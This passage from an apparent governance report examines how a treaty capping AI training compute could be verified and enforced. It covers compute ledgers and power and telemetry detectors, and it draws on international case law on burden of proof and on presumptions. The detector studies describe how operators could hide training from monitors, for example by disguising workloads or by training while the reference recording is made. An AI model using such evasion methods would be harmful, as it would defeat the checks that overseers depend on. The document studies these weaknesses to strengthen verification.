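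Several researchers have recently proposed ledgers that cover everything an AI company does. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute between purposes such as research and serving customers. Outside auditors would check that the chips they can see did what the company claims, and that the company has no others.

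Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a company's declared figures could be checked. The company would log every job, with its chip-hours, the type of chip, the person or account responsible and, for research, the code and data. It would convert different chips to a common unit, such as H100 equivalents, and sort the jobs by whether they could help make AI more capable. It would also estimate idle time from spare chips, breakdowns and new equipment not yet in use. Every two weeks or so, it would publish the totals along with any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. In one example, 64% of the company's compute goes on research to improve capabilities, 19% on serving customers and 7% is idle.

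Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could withstand a company determined to cheat. They argue that additional audit measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat. The 6% figure is their own estimate and not the result of a trial.

A 6% error matters more when the company is larger or the cap is lower. At the facility with 1,000 H100s, 6% of the chip time over 90 days could supply about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, well below a cap of 10^24. A company with 100,000 H100s could do about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 6% of its chip time over the same period, which is enough for 18 runs at that cap but far below a cap of 10^27. Dean and Larsen designed their system to measure what share of a company's compute goes to capabilities research, and an error of a few percentage points matters less for that purpose.

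### How much can a power meter rule out?

The most direct way to fill in a ledger would be to have the chips count their own operations. H100s already contain counters that track FLOP, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes them as weak evidence against a cheating operator, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and the chip's own software can access them. It cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop tamper-resistant versions, plus another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Meanwhile, researchers have been testing sensors outside the chip, where the operator's software can't alter the readings.

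In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) examined how much hidden computation a power meter could miss. This is hard to determine because an arithmetic operation doesn't use a fixed amount of energy. On the Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, they found that the most energy-intensive operations used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive. Most of this difference came from the number format, while the values of the numbers accounted for a factor of about two. The same amount of electricity could therefore power many more operations of one kind than of another.

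Kimpson and colleagues express hidden work as a share of the work the chip could do at full speed in the format the operator declared. If the verifier knows only the energy used and the declared format, hidden work could reach 1.16 times that capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work might use a faster format. This theoretical maximum assumes that every condition favors the cheater at once. But the researchers also ran honest and dishonest jobs that used the same total energy, and in the dishonest ones the hidden work reached 0.41 of capacity.

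The maximum falls to 0.34 if the verifier can rerun the declared work on its own chips and observe the clock speed of the operator's chips. It falls to 0.059 if the verifier can also assume that the hidden work resembles the AI workloads in the experiment and that the chip's background power stays within the range for a chip in use. No verifier can yet observe the clock speed reliably, and without it the maximum stays at about 1 even if the verifier reruns the work.

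At full speed, 1,000 H100s could do about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. To rule out a hidden run over a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the verifier would have to show that hidden work used less than about 13% of that capacity. Nobody has shown that the A100 results apply to H100s, but if they do, the verifier could set that limit only by making assumptions about the kind of work being hidden. Power readings can support other evidence about the size of a run, but they can't replace a ledger.

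### Telling training from other work

A verifier could try to establish when the chips were training instead of measuring how much arithmetic they did. It could check those hours against the ledger and put them into the hardware formula. The published results for this approach are more encouraging.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 AI models, or did other computing. A program trained on recordings of some of the models could tell training, running a model and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't encountered.

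They then made 680 more recordings in which they disguised the training in four ways, and tested the program on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth only 48–88% of the time, but adding a rule that looks for the brief dip in power when a model's parameters change raised that to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by between 28% and 69%. An operator who loses half its training speed needs twice as many chip-hours for the same run, which leaves more chip-hours unaccounted for in the ledger.

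In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the chips' built-in sensors, which report power, temperature, memory use and other measurements once a second. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, they identified training with 98.2% accuracy. They also tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds, alternately improving the disguises and the detector. Against disguises the detector hadn't learned from, accuracy averaged 92.2% but fell to between 43% and 87% in the hardest cases. The method also requires some way to stop the operator from altering the readings, which is a serious weakness if the operator owns the chips.

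Both of these detectors look for training in general. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method closer to checking a declaration. The verifier records a chip's electric current while the chip does the declared work, and a program learns the pattern from those recordings, without needing examples of cheating. The program then raises an alarm whenever the current looks different.

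Kimpson made 23.4 hours of recordings on one H200. The test day included 188 episodes of hidden training among declared work, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes. The program detected all of them, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for more than 8 of those hours and was running a model for less than half an hour. That is too little to show how often the program would raise false alarms for an honest operator with a busy data centre, and the data are compatible with as many as six an hour.

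The program also depends on a good reference recording. Kimpson found that when the reference left out idle time, the program raised alarms almost constantly while the chip was idle, so a verifier would know something was wrong. But when the reference included some training, the program failed without warning. After Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the program missed the best-hidden training completely and raised no extra alarms on declared work. An operator could therefore hide later training from the program by also training while the verifier makes the reference recording.

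Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording and later test the monitor with work they know is training. The test has to resemble the kind of training an operator might hide, because the corrupted monitor still caught obvious training more than 99% of the time. The recording should also span several days, because with references from a single session, the monitor wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

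An alarm in this system means that the chip did something the operator hadn't declared, but not necessarily that it was training. The program gave non-AI work much the same scores as hidden training, and it flagged a run that threw away every change to the model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

### From one chip to a data centre

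A large training run uses thousands of chips at once. About once a second, the chips stop calculating and exchange results, so the power use of the whole cluster drops and then recovers. A chip training alone has no other chips to exchange results with, and when Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured one A100, this rhythm changed its power use by only about 0.4%. In this respect, a data centre could be easier to monitor than a single chip.

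*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses simulated power readings for a whole facility to study how well training can be detected. If the operator doesn't try to hide it, a meter that takes two readings a second can detect at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The most effective way of disrupting the rhythm of the power draw hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the detector still caught 87% of runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. In small training experiments, disrupting the rhythm enough to hide training required 93–267% more compute to get an equally good model. Under a compute cap, that extra compute would also count towards the limit.

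These numbers are promising, but they come from a simulation. Kimpson and colleagues devised its model of how power use varies when a data centre serves users, and they haven't checked it against real measurements. Other work with a regular rhythm can also set off the detector. They plan to study real training on many chips but don't yet have the equipment.

Other problems get harder as facilities grow. Kimpson's program had to learn three kinds of declared work for one small model. A company that serves dozens of models to millions of users would have to record many more, and nobody knows how well the method would work there. An operator with thousands of chips can also choose how to spread declared and hidden work among them, which is why Kimpson and colleagues offer no version of their power-meter limit for a whole facility. Rahman and Tajdari tested groups of up to eight chips and detected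 at least 99.6% of the training that ran across several chips, but their detector wrongly flagged about 3% of other work. If it judged 1,000 chips separately, around 30 could be under suspicion at any time in a facility that was doing no training.

None of these detectors measures the size of a run, either. Even a perfect one would show only how many chip-hours were used for training, and utilisation could still be anywhere from 20% to 60%. In some disputes, the chip-hours would be enough to show that a run was legal. If the chips in the worked example trained for 421,000 chip-hours, as the operator's ledger showed, the run used between 3 × 10^23 and 9 × 10^23 FLOP, and it was legal anywhere in that range. If they trained for the 910,000 chip-hours that the electricity readings suggested, the range is 6.5 × 10^23 to 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The cap falls inside that range, so the verifier would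 need the operator's training logs to narrow it down.

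## Who has to prove a breach between states, and can a treaty change that?

When measurements leave the size of a training run in doubt, the operator's own records may be the only way to settle it. An operator who withholds them expects the doubt to help it. In disputes between states it usually does, because by default the party that alleges a fact has to prove it.

The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, has applied this rule many times. Tomka and Proulx (2015), in *The Evidentiary Practice of the World Court*, compare it to the rule in ordinary civil trials. They say the usual standard of proof is also similar, in that a fact must be more likely than not to be true. The Court has few other fixed rules on evidence. It accepts almost any kind and decides case by case how much weight to give it.

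How the Court assesses evidence would affect how much weight a declaration carries. Tomka and Proulx note that in a 2005 judgment on fighting between Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Court was cautious about material that a party had prepared specially for the case. It preferred evidence from the time of the events, and paid particular attention to reliable statements that went against the interests of the state making them. By those standards, a declaration is good evidence that a run took place, and of its location and operator, because the operator admitted these things before any dispute began. It is weaker evidence of the run's size, since an operator near the cap has a reason to understate it.

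### What control of the territory changes

The leading case on evidence that an accuser can't access is the International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949). On October 22, 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu, and 44 people died. British minesweepers found 22 mines there three weeks later, but Britain couldn't establish who had laid them. The court treated Britain's accusations separately.

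One accusation was that Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. A former Yugoslav naval officer testified that he had seen mines loaded onto two ships, which left port shortly before the explosions. The Court rejected the accusation because such a grave charge required more certainty than this evidence provided.

Britain also argued that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them. The Court held that Albania's control of the waters was not enough by itself to presume that knowledge or to shift the burden of proof. But a state in Albania's position may have to give an explanation, and it can't just reply that it knows nothing. And since its control often prevents the victim from obtaining direct proof, the victim may rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt.

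Britain won on this point because the Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. Albania had watched the strait closely and had fired towards ships there. After the minefield was discovered, its government protested about the British minesweepers but not about the mines. Naval experts appointed by the Court estimated that laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, and the nearest mine was only 500 metres from the shore. The experts also ran a test on a moonless night, in which observers at one of the Albanian lookout posts saw and heard a blacked-out boat pass.

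A dispute about a training run could easily follow the same pattern. The host state controls access to its data centres, so the accuser may have only indirect evidence. An illegal run on its territory wouldn't by itself prove that the government knew about it. But if officials had visited the site during the run and a state company had supplied the electricity, an adjudicator might well infer that the government knew.

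The International Court of Justice gave special weight to a series of connected facts that lead logically to a single conclusion. The electricity readings in the earlier example wouldn't lead to a single conclusion, because a legal run at low utilisation could also explain them.

In *Corfu Channel*, Britain, the accusing state, swept the strait for mines against Albania's wishes, partly to secure them as evidence. The Court held that this violated Albania's sovereignty but still took the mines into account. Tomka and Proulx explain that Albania hadn't objected to their use as evidence. A state that hacked into a foreign data centre to copy its training logs might likewise break the law and still be able to use them as evidence.

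### Evidence that only one side holds

In the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, Argentina accused Uruguay of letting a mill pollute the river between them. Argentina argued that because the treaty governing the river took a precautionary approach, Uruguay had to prove that the mill would do no significant damage. Tomka and Proulx report that the Court held that precaution might help in interpreting the treaty, but didn't reverse the burden of proof or split it equally between the two states. Uruguay did, however, have a duty to cooperate by providing any relevant evidence it had.

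The preamble to the draft compute treaty by Scher and colleagues expresses alarm that superintelligence would kill everyone. A court that followed *Pulp Mills* probably wouldn't treat such language as a reason to make an accused state prove its innocence. Negotiators who want the accused state to bear that burden would have to say so explicitly in the treaty.

Later that year, in *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* (2010), the International Court of Justice required less proof from the accusing state. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had detained and expelled Diallo, a Guinean citizen, and Guinea said the authorities had denied him procedural rights. The Court held that it couldn't generally require Guinea to prove that something hadn't happened. An authority that follows its procedures can usually produce documents to show it, so neither side alone bears the burden of proof in a case like this.

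In one of the main factual disputes, Congo claimed to have released Diallo two days after his arrest in November 1995 and to have rearrested him in January. Because Congo had no documents for either event, the Court found that he had spent 66 days in continuous detention. But the Court dismissed Guinea's claim of death threats because there was no evidence for it. Guinea also alleged a second detention of 17 days, and the Court accepted only the last part of it, which Congo had admitted.

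The International Court of Justice added that a missing record doesn't always prove that a state neglected its duty. The inference depends on whether the duty normally produces written documents and on how much time has passed. The duty to declare a training run does produce them, since an operator performs it by filing a declaration. If an accuser proves that a run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP took place and alleges that it was undeclared, an honest operator can answer by producing the declaration.

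Training logs are a less certain case, because developers normally keep them but an operator could plausibly have deleted logs from several years ago. Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues lets the treaty's technical body request any documentation about a declared run, but sets no period for which operators must keep it. Adding one would not change the burden of proof, but it would help accusers a good deal because an operator could no longer explain missing logs as routine deletion.

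### What does a refusal prove?

International judges have been reluctant to draw an adverse inference when a party withholds evidence, which matters if an operator has logs and won't show them. In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice asked Britain for naval orders that might have shown whether its ships were there to spy on Albania's coastal defences. Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy. The Court drew no conclusion from the refusal beyond what the events suggested, and found that the ships' passage had been lawful.

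Tomka and Proulx cite *Corfu Channel* as a case where the Court inferred facts against a state that had withheld evidence. But the passage they quote is about Albania's control of its territory and doesn't mention a refusal to provide evidence. They also note that the Court declined to draw such inferences in its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) faced a similar problem when Brazil accused Canada of subsidising aircraft exports. Canada refused to give the panel information about its export credit agency's loans and other debt financing, and the panel chose not to treat the refusal as evidence against Canada. Both countries appealed, and the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in *Canada – Measures Affecting the Export of Civilian Aircraft* (1999). According to *Dispute Settlement*, a Canadian government summary, the Appellate Body found no legal error in the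 panel's choice. It also agreed that Brazil hadn't made a prima facie case (one strong enough to win if the other side offers no answer) that the financing gave the industry a benefit.

How much a refusal proves depends on how often innocent parties refuse too. Suppose operators who broke the cap refuse access to their logs 60% of the time, and innocent ones, worried about trade secrets, refuse 20% of the time. A refusal would then triple the odds of a breach. In the earlier example, where the electricity readings put the probability of a breach at about 77%, a refusal would raise it to about 91%, just past a 90% standard of proof. If the accuser had little more than a rumour, and the probability was only 20%, a refusal would raise it to about 43%.

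Reversing the burden of proof would change who wins the weaker case. An operator who had to show with 90% confidence that it stayed under the cap would lose if the probability of a breach were 43%. It would also have lost at 20%, the probability before anyone had asked for its logs. A reversed burden can therefore let the accuser win with very little evidence, whereas an adverse inference fills a gap in a case the accuser has already partly made.

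### The rules in the MIRI draft

States can agree on other rules in a treaty, and the UN Security Council sometimes imposes special duties, as it did on Iraq in 1991. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets out in advance how to resolve several kinds of doubt, mostly without using the language of proof.

| Question | Rule in the draft | Result if doubt remains |
|---|---|---|
| May a run in the reporting tier start? | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing | The run doesn't start |
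| May chips in a monitored facility stay on? | The technical body must have enough assurance about their use | The chips go off |
| Has a state really destroyed an old chip? | The technical body must arrange certification of its destruction | The chip still counts as working |
| Was an illegal run aimed at superintelligence? | Assumed, if the run was unauthorised and violated Article IV's limits | The assumption stands |
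| Did a state break the treaty? | The Executive Council decides | The draft doesn't specify |

The assumption about superintelligence in Article II is the closest thing to a legal presumption. It applies to AI development that lacks explicit authorisation from the technical body and violates the limits in Article IV, which contains the cap and the reporting tier. An accuser must still prove both facts, but not the purpose of the development, which would be very hard to prove from chip counts and power readings.

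The clause doesn't mention any way to rebut the assumption, so a university that broke the cap through a counting error might be unable to argue that it never meant to build a superintelligence. It is also unclear whether an undeclared run below the cap violates Article IV's "limits" or only its reporting duty. The assumption doesn't cover the size of an undeclared run.

For declared runs, the parties could dispute the approval itself. If an operator had permission for 6 × 10^23 FLOP and used 1.3 × 10^24, it would say that its run was authorised, and the accuser would reply that the other 7 × 10^23 FLOP were not. The written approval ought to state a maximum, because otherwise the parties could disagree about whether the assumption applies.

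Unlike a presumption, the rules on approval and on switching off chips apply without anyone having to accuse the operator of anything. If the operator doesn't give the technical body sufficient access to its data, the technical body can deny the run for that reason alone. Under Article VII, if the technical body can't get enough assurance that chips are staying within the rules, their owner must switch them off. The chips must then be monitored, by inspectors or other approved methods, to confirm that they stay off. Having to switch them off doesn't give the owner a record as a treaty violator.

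This avoids most of the difficulty of proving a breach, but honest operators lose chip time. The draft doesn't define how much assurance is enough, and today's methods leave a lot of doubt. Scher and colleagues accept that, until better technology exists, verification would probably require continuous on-site monitoring or switching the chips off.

Article XI, which Scher and colleagues adapted from the Chemical Weapons Convention, covers disputes about past conduct. They shortened the Convention's deadline for answering a request for clarification from ten days to five because digital developments can spread quickly. An accusing state that isn't satisfied with the answer can turn to the Executive Council, which may ask for more documents, hold closed technical sessions or approve an inspection. Article XI doesn't specify who bears the burden of proof, how convincing the evidence must be,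 or what happens if the accused state misses the deadline.

A court would probably fill the first of these gaps with the default rule and require the accuser to prove the breach. But the Executive Council isn't a court. It initially consists of the United States and China, and all its "proactive" decisions need consensus. The draft doesn't define "proactive". If the term covers findings of a violation, either country could block a finding against itself, however strong the evidence. A rule about the burden of proof would then matter most in disputes about other countries, unless the treaty also barred members from voting on their own cases.

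### When silence meant approval

*Article IV*, an earlier version of the treaty text, was published online to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It allowed an operator to treat a declared run as approved if the authority hadn't responded within 30 days. The authority could extend this period as often as it liked by giving notice, and states could appeal against excessive delays. The later draft by Scher and colleagues requires written approval, so a run can't begin if the authority doesn't respond.

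The earlier rule protected operators from a slow bureaucracy, since the authority had to act to stop the 30-day clock. But it could have complicated later disputes. An operator might file an incomplete declaration, hear nothing in that time and begin training. If the verifier later found a discrepancy, the operator could say that the authority had approved the run, and the authority could reply that nobody had examined it. They would then have to argue about whether the operator had described the run well enough for the approval to count.

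Written approval makes these disputes much easier to resolve, because the operator either has the document or doesn't. It also fits the assumption in Article II, which applies only to development without explicit authorisation. But an honest operator can lose months, or a whole project, because one inspector won't sign. The draft doesn't require inspectors to give reasons, and it drops the earlier version's appeal against delays. A government could use its inspectors to hold back a rival's legal research without having to prove anything was wrong with it.

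The exemptions that Scher and colleagues allow for activities such as medical AI may include a presumption of approval for runs in the reporting tier. An inspector who objected to such a run would presumably need a reason.

### Should graver responses need stronger proof?

The Executive Council can respond to a violation with anything from extra monitoring to a recommendation that states take "protective actions". These include sabotaging computer systems, seizing chips and destroying data centres by military force. It would be odd to require the same proof for all of the Council's possible responses.

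A simple calculation shows why. Let a be the harm from acting against an innocent state, and b the harm from failing to act against a guilty one. If p is the probability of guilt, acting does less expected harm when (1 − p) × a is smaller than p × b, or when p is above a ÷ (a + b). Extra monitoring does an innocent state little harm, so a might be 1 and b might be 9. Monitoring is then justified once p passes 10%. Bombing an innocent state's data centre could kill people and start a war, so a might be 9 and b might be 1. The threshold is then 90%.

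International judges already do something similar by requiring stronger evidence for grave charges. Britain's evidence about the Yugoslav ships failed in *Corfu Channel* partly because collusion was such a serious accusation. However, the International Court of Justice was deciding what Albania had done, not whether to use force. Tomka and Proulx quote several phrases from later judgments, including "clear", "persuasive" and "convincing" evidence, and none comes with a percentage. A treaty could borrow one of these phrases, but negotiators would still need to agree on what it meant for a measurement with a known margin of error.

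Article XII of the draft allows protective actions when there is "credible evidence" that someone is carrying out, or is about to carry out, activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence in violation of the treaty. The draft does not define the term. Evidence that gives a 77% chance of a breach could easily be credible, although it would fail a 90% standard. Article II may also allow an accuser with credible evidence of an unauthorised run over the cap to assume that the run was aimed at superintelligence.

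The draft requires protective actions to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Outside emergencies, states should try measures such as sanctions first. A state taking action must publish a statement of its targets and its conditions for stopping, but the statement doesn't have to include the evidence. The Executive Council reviews the action, though apparently only once it is under way. If the Council needs consensus to condemn an action, the United States and China could each block condemnation of their own.

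The draft makes it procedurally harder to inspect a suspicious data centre than to attack it. A challenge inspection requires "credible information" and the consensus of the Executive Council, so China or the United States could veto one on its own territory. The other country could still take protective action, including an attack, without the Council's prior approval.

Scher and colleagues keep the standard low because they believe that a superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. This belief makes b enormous, so the calculation justifies drastic action even when guilt is fairly unlikely.

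That argument is much weaker for a run just over the cap. Scher and colleagues set the cap below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous with current algorithms, partly to leave a margin for better algorithms. Models above the cap are already in public use. Missing a run of 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore be far less harmful than missing one a thousand times larger. The calculation also compares attacking with doing nothing, but a state usually has milder options. If switching off the suspected chips would remove most of the danger, only the remaining danger can justify an attack.

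Speed is a better argument for acting on weak evidence. A facility with 100,000 H100s at half their rated speed could reach the cap in under six hours, while the accused state has five days to provide clarification. By the time anyone had met a high standard of proof, the model would exist. But this argument mainly supports a low standard for quick steps that can be reversed if the suspicion turns out to be wrong, such as pausing a run or turning off chips.

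### Secrets and managed access

An innocent operator may have good reasons to withhold the records that would clear it. Training code and data can be very valuable to competitors, and a military data centre may hold classified material. *Corfu Channel* suggests that a state can plead secrecy without much harm to its case.

The International Court of Justice was less accommodating in *Diallo*. Congo argued that national security had prevented it from giving Diallo a hearing before it expelled him. The human rights treaty in that case allowed an exception for compelling reasons of national security, but the court held that Congo had to show that such reasons existed, and Congo had offered no tangible evidence. A compute treaty could likewise let operators withhold sensitive records but require them to justify each refusal.

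Managed access is another answer to the problem. The host lets inspectors see enough to check a particular claim but controls what else they can see or take away. Scher and colleagues include several such measures. The technical body's staff examine data under supervision, with access logs and protections against copying. Inspectors can't remove data or storage devices from the training facility. Sensitive sites may have more automated monitoring and admit foreign inspectors to fewer areas.

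These measures would also make a refusal more informative. In the earlier illustration, if they cut the share of innocent states that refuse from 20% to 5%, a refusal would multiply the odds of a breach by twelve instead of three. The electricity readings and the refusal together would then put the probability of a breach at about 98%. The case that began as a 20% rumour would reach only 75%.

An accuser's secrecy can also hurt an honest operator. An accusation may rest on evidence from spy satellites or from a whistleblower whose identity the treaty protects. In *Diallo*, the International Court of Justice relied on evidence that both sides had been able to challenge, but Article XI of the draft requires an accuser to share only its concern, not its evidence. An operator can use its chip-hour ledger to answer a claim about a particular building in a particular month, but can do very little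 about a claim that an unnamed source saw something suspicious.

Managed access works only if the operator trusts the people who see its records, and the draft's rules on sharing information conflict. Inspectors on a challenge inspection may give the Executive Council only information relevant to the treaty, but the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. A Chinese company that showed its training logs to the technical body would have to expect American officials to see whatever that body had recorded.

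The earlier version offered more confidentiality. Under *Article IV*, the authority shared information about declared runs only if it found a violation, and then gave all the treaty's members enough to judge for themselves. Operators would probably have been more willing to open their records on those terms. But Washington and Beijing would have had to trust the authority whenever it reported no violation, and Scher and colleagues think both will insist on checking for themselves.

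## When is it justified to presume that an undeclared run broke the cap?

An operator who trains a large model without declaring the run has broken the treaty, whether or not the run passed the cap. An accuser will often argue that the run must also have passed the cap, because nobody hides a legal run. Whether a treaty should adopt that presumption depends on how often it would be correct, and on whether an operator who stayed under the cap could prove it.

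Wolfrum (2007), in *Taking and Assessing Evidence in International Adjudication*, distinguishes two kinds of presumption. Judges draw a presumption of fact themselves, when they know from general experience that one fact usually goes with another. A presumption of law comes from a text such as a treaty. Wolfrum's example is a 2005 protocol on crimes at sea. Under certain conditions, if a warship asks a foreign vessel's home state for permission to board and gets no reply within four hours, the protocol treats the silence as permission.

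States could write a similar rule about undeclared runs. They would first have to choose what to presume: that the operator meant to hide the run, that the run broke the cap, or that its purpose was forbidden.

### A ladder of presumptions

The mildest rule would presume that the operator deliberately failed to declare the run. To rebut that presumption, the operator would have to show how much compute its staff expected the run to use when the declaration was due. If its planning documents forecast 6 × 10^21 FLOP and the reporting threshold was 10^22, the staff had no reason to declare the run. Most companies could produce such documents, which would be more convincing if a cloud company also held a dated copy. A small laboratory that plans its work informally might have no such records.

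Even a deliberate omission doesn't prove a breach of the cap. An operator might hide a run of 10^23 FLOP to protect a trade secret, or because it expected a foreign inspector to veto the run.

A stronger rule would presume that the run broke the cap. The operator could rebut this presumption with its training logs, or with the model and the data, which allow the verifier to calculate the compute. An operator who kept these can usually show how large the recorded run was. Showing that this was the whole run is much harder, because the operator has to prove that no further training took place elsewhere. Wolfrum suggests that judges may accept weaker proof when a party has to prove a negative.

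An operator who has lost its records may still be able to show that its chips could not have done enough computation to break the cap. For example, 64 H100s running for 30 days could perform at most about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP at their rated 16-bit speed, a sixth of a 10^24 cap. This defence works best for small operators, who are also the least likely to have kept good records, and a company with 10,000 chips can't use it.

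The strongest rule would presume a prohibited purpose, as Article II of the draft by Scher and colleagues does for some unauthorised development aimed at superintelligence. A developer of weather models could probably rebut this presumption by showing its training data. A developer of a general chatbot would have much more difficulty, since a company trying to build superintelligence might train the same kind of model on the same data. Internal emails might help, but no document can prove that a company had no further ambitions.

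An accuser doesn't need to presume the run's purpose to prove a breach, because the cap applies whatever the run is for. Purpose matters mainly when other states decide how harshly to respond. If they presumed it, they would be relying on the weakest evidence for the decision with the most severe consequences.

### How often would the presumption be right?

Suppose that 2% of runs large enough to need a declaration exceed the cap, and that operators leave undeclared 95% of the runs over the cap and 1% of the runs under it. These figures are invented, since no treaty exists to supply real ones. Out of 10,000 runs, 200 would exceed the cap, and 190 of them would be undeclared. Of the 9,800 runs under the cap, 98 would be undeclared. The chance that an undeclared run was over the cap would then be 190 in 288, or about 66%.

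If 10% of the runs under the cap went undeclared, there would be 980 of them, and the chance that an accuser was correct in presuming that an undeclared run broke the cap would fall to about 16%, even though cheats behaved exactly as before.

In general, let b be the share of runs that exceed the cap, h the share of those that go undeclared, and q the share of runs under the cap that go undeclared. The probability that an undeclared run broke the cap is:

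b × h ÷ (b × h + (1 − b) × q)

With the figures above for b and h, q must be below about 1.9% for the presumption to be right more than half the time. To meet a 90% standard of proof without other evidence, q would have to be about 0.2%, or one run in 500. Very few reporting systems are likely to do that well, especially in their first years.

Other evidence can make up for a high rate of omission. The table shows how the probability changes if the verifier also has readings that are three or ten times as likely to come from a run over the cap as from one under it.

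| Runs under the cap that go undeclared | No other evidence | Readings three times as likely | Readings ten times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 91% | 97% | 99% |
| 1% | 66% | 85% | 95% |
| 5% | 28% | 54% | 79% |
| 10% | 16% | 37% | 66% |

The result also depends on how common cheating is. If only 0.2% of runs exceeded the cap, the probability that an undeclared run broke it would be 16%, even with an omission rate of 1%. A presumption would therefore be least accurate under a treaty that almost everyone obeyed.

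The runs that a verifier finds may also differ from those it misses, because an operator who forgot to file won't have hidden its chips. If the verifier found 80% of the undeclared runs under the cap but only 20% of those over it, the 66% in the first example would drop to about a third.

A presumption about the operator's purpose is even weaker. If a quarter of the operators who break the cap are trying to build superintelligence, the 66% chance that the run broke the cap implies only a 16% chance that it did so for that purpose.

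### Why might an honest operator fail to declare?

An operator can't declare a run that it doesn't know it will carry out. Erben and colleagues list six points at which a developer learns more about its compute total:

| Point | Timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Approximate model size and the most compute available |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Rough model size and amount of data |
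| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Estimates based on smaller trial runs |
| Commitment of resources | Up to 2 weeks before | Final set-up and the chips assigned to it |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use |
| End of training | Typically after 2–6 months | The exact total |

Given the fourth point, an operator who claims not to have known the approximate total needs a good explanation. But the list describes the leading developers, and Erben and colleagues base it partly on the assumption that organisations plan carefully before they spend a lot of money. MIRI estimates that a run at a cap of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, which implies about $10,000 for a run at a reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP. A thousand H100s at 40% utilisation would finish the smaller run in seven hours. A doctoral student could start one without consulting anyone who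 knew the treaty's rules.

Poor forecasts will mostly lead operators to omit runs that end up near the reporting threshold. Suppose an operator plans a run of 8 × 10^21 FLOP, has to repeat some of the work after a hardware failure, and ends up at 1.1 × 10^22. It should have declared the run, but the run used only about a ninetieth of the compute the cap allows. A run planned at under 10^22 FLOP would break the cap only if it used more than 100 times the forecast compute.

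The same is true of continuous training. A company that kept updating a model at 10^20 FLOP a day would pass the reporting threshold after 100 days, perhaps without noticing, but would take more than 27 years to reach the cap.

Even a rough estimate of a run's size should change how strongly an omission suggests a breach. Suppose the verifier can show that a run used at least 10^23 FLOP. Among runs that large, perhaps 10% exceed the cap and only 0.5% of the others go undeclared. If operators leave 95% of the runs over the cap undeclared, the probability that an undeclared run of this size broke the cap is about 95%. A treaty that applied one presumption to the whole reporting tier would ignore run size and treat a student's undeclared run the same as a secret project's.

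Post-training can cause larger mistakes. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of Meta's post-training for its Llama 3 405B model took 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, only about 1% as much as pre-training. That stage alone would exceed the MIRI draft's separate post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP. A company might regard such work as a routine update and not think to declare it. It would then be right to presume that the run broke the limit, but not that the company deliberately left it undeclared.

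If a law counts all of a model's training, a company that adapts someone else's model also needs to know how much compute the original developer used. Erben and colleagues would require notice once the company is reasonably certain that the combined total will exceed the threshold. But most developers don't publish detailed compute figures, so the company may have to guess.

Disagreements over what to count can produce the largest gaps. AlphaGo Zero, a program from DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, who would count both, choosing each move during this practice took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and learning from that move took only about 10^11. At that ratio, an operator who counted only the learning could honestly record a run of 5 × 10^21 FLOP, below the reporting threshold, when the total was about 2.7 × 10^24, well over the cap.

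One proposal would not count the compute used to create training data that other developers could reuse. This distinction is sensible, but two engineers could easily disagree about whether other developers could reuse a particular dataset. Unless the treaty settles such questions in advance, a presumption could punish operators for choosing a different but reasonable counting rule.

### Fish, foreign assets and AI models

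The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) considered a similar inference in *The "Monte Confurco" Case* (2000). That November, a French frigate stopped the *Monte Confurco*, a fishing vessel from Seychelles, in France's exclusive economic zone around the Kerguelen Islands in the southern Indian Ocean. French law required any vessel entering the zone to announce its presence and declare the fish it was carrying. The *Monte Confurco* had done neither, and had 158 tonnes of toothfish on board. A French court held that these facts raised a presumption that the crew had caught all of it illegally in the zone.

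Under French law, the maximum fine for failing to give notice was 1 million francs. Illegal fishing added 500,000 francs for every tonne above two, so the maximum for the whole catch was 79 million. The French court demanded a bond of 56.4 million francs to release the ship, apparently assuming that a trial judge would impose fines for about half the catch.

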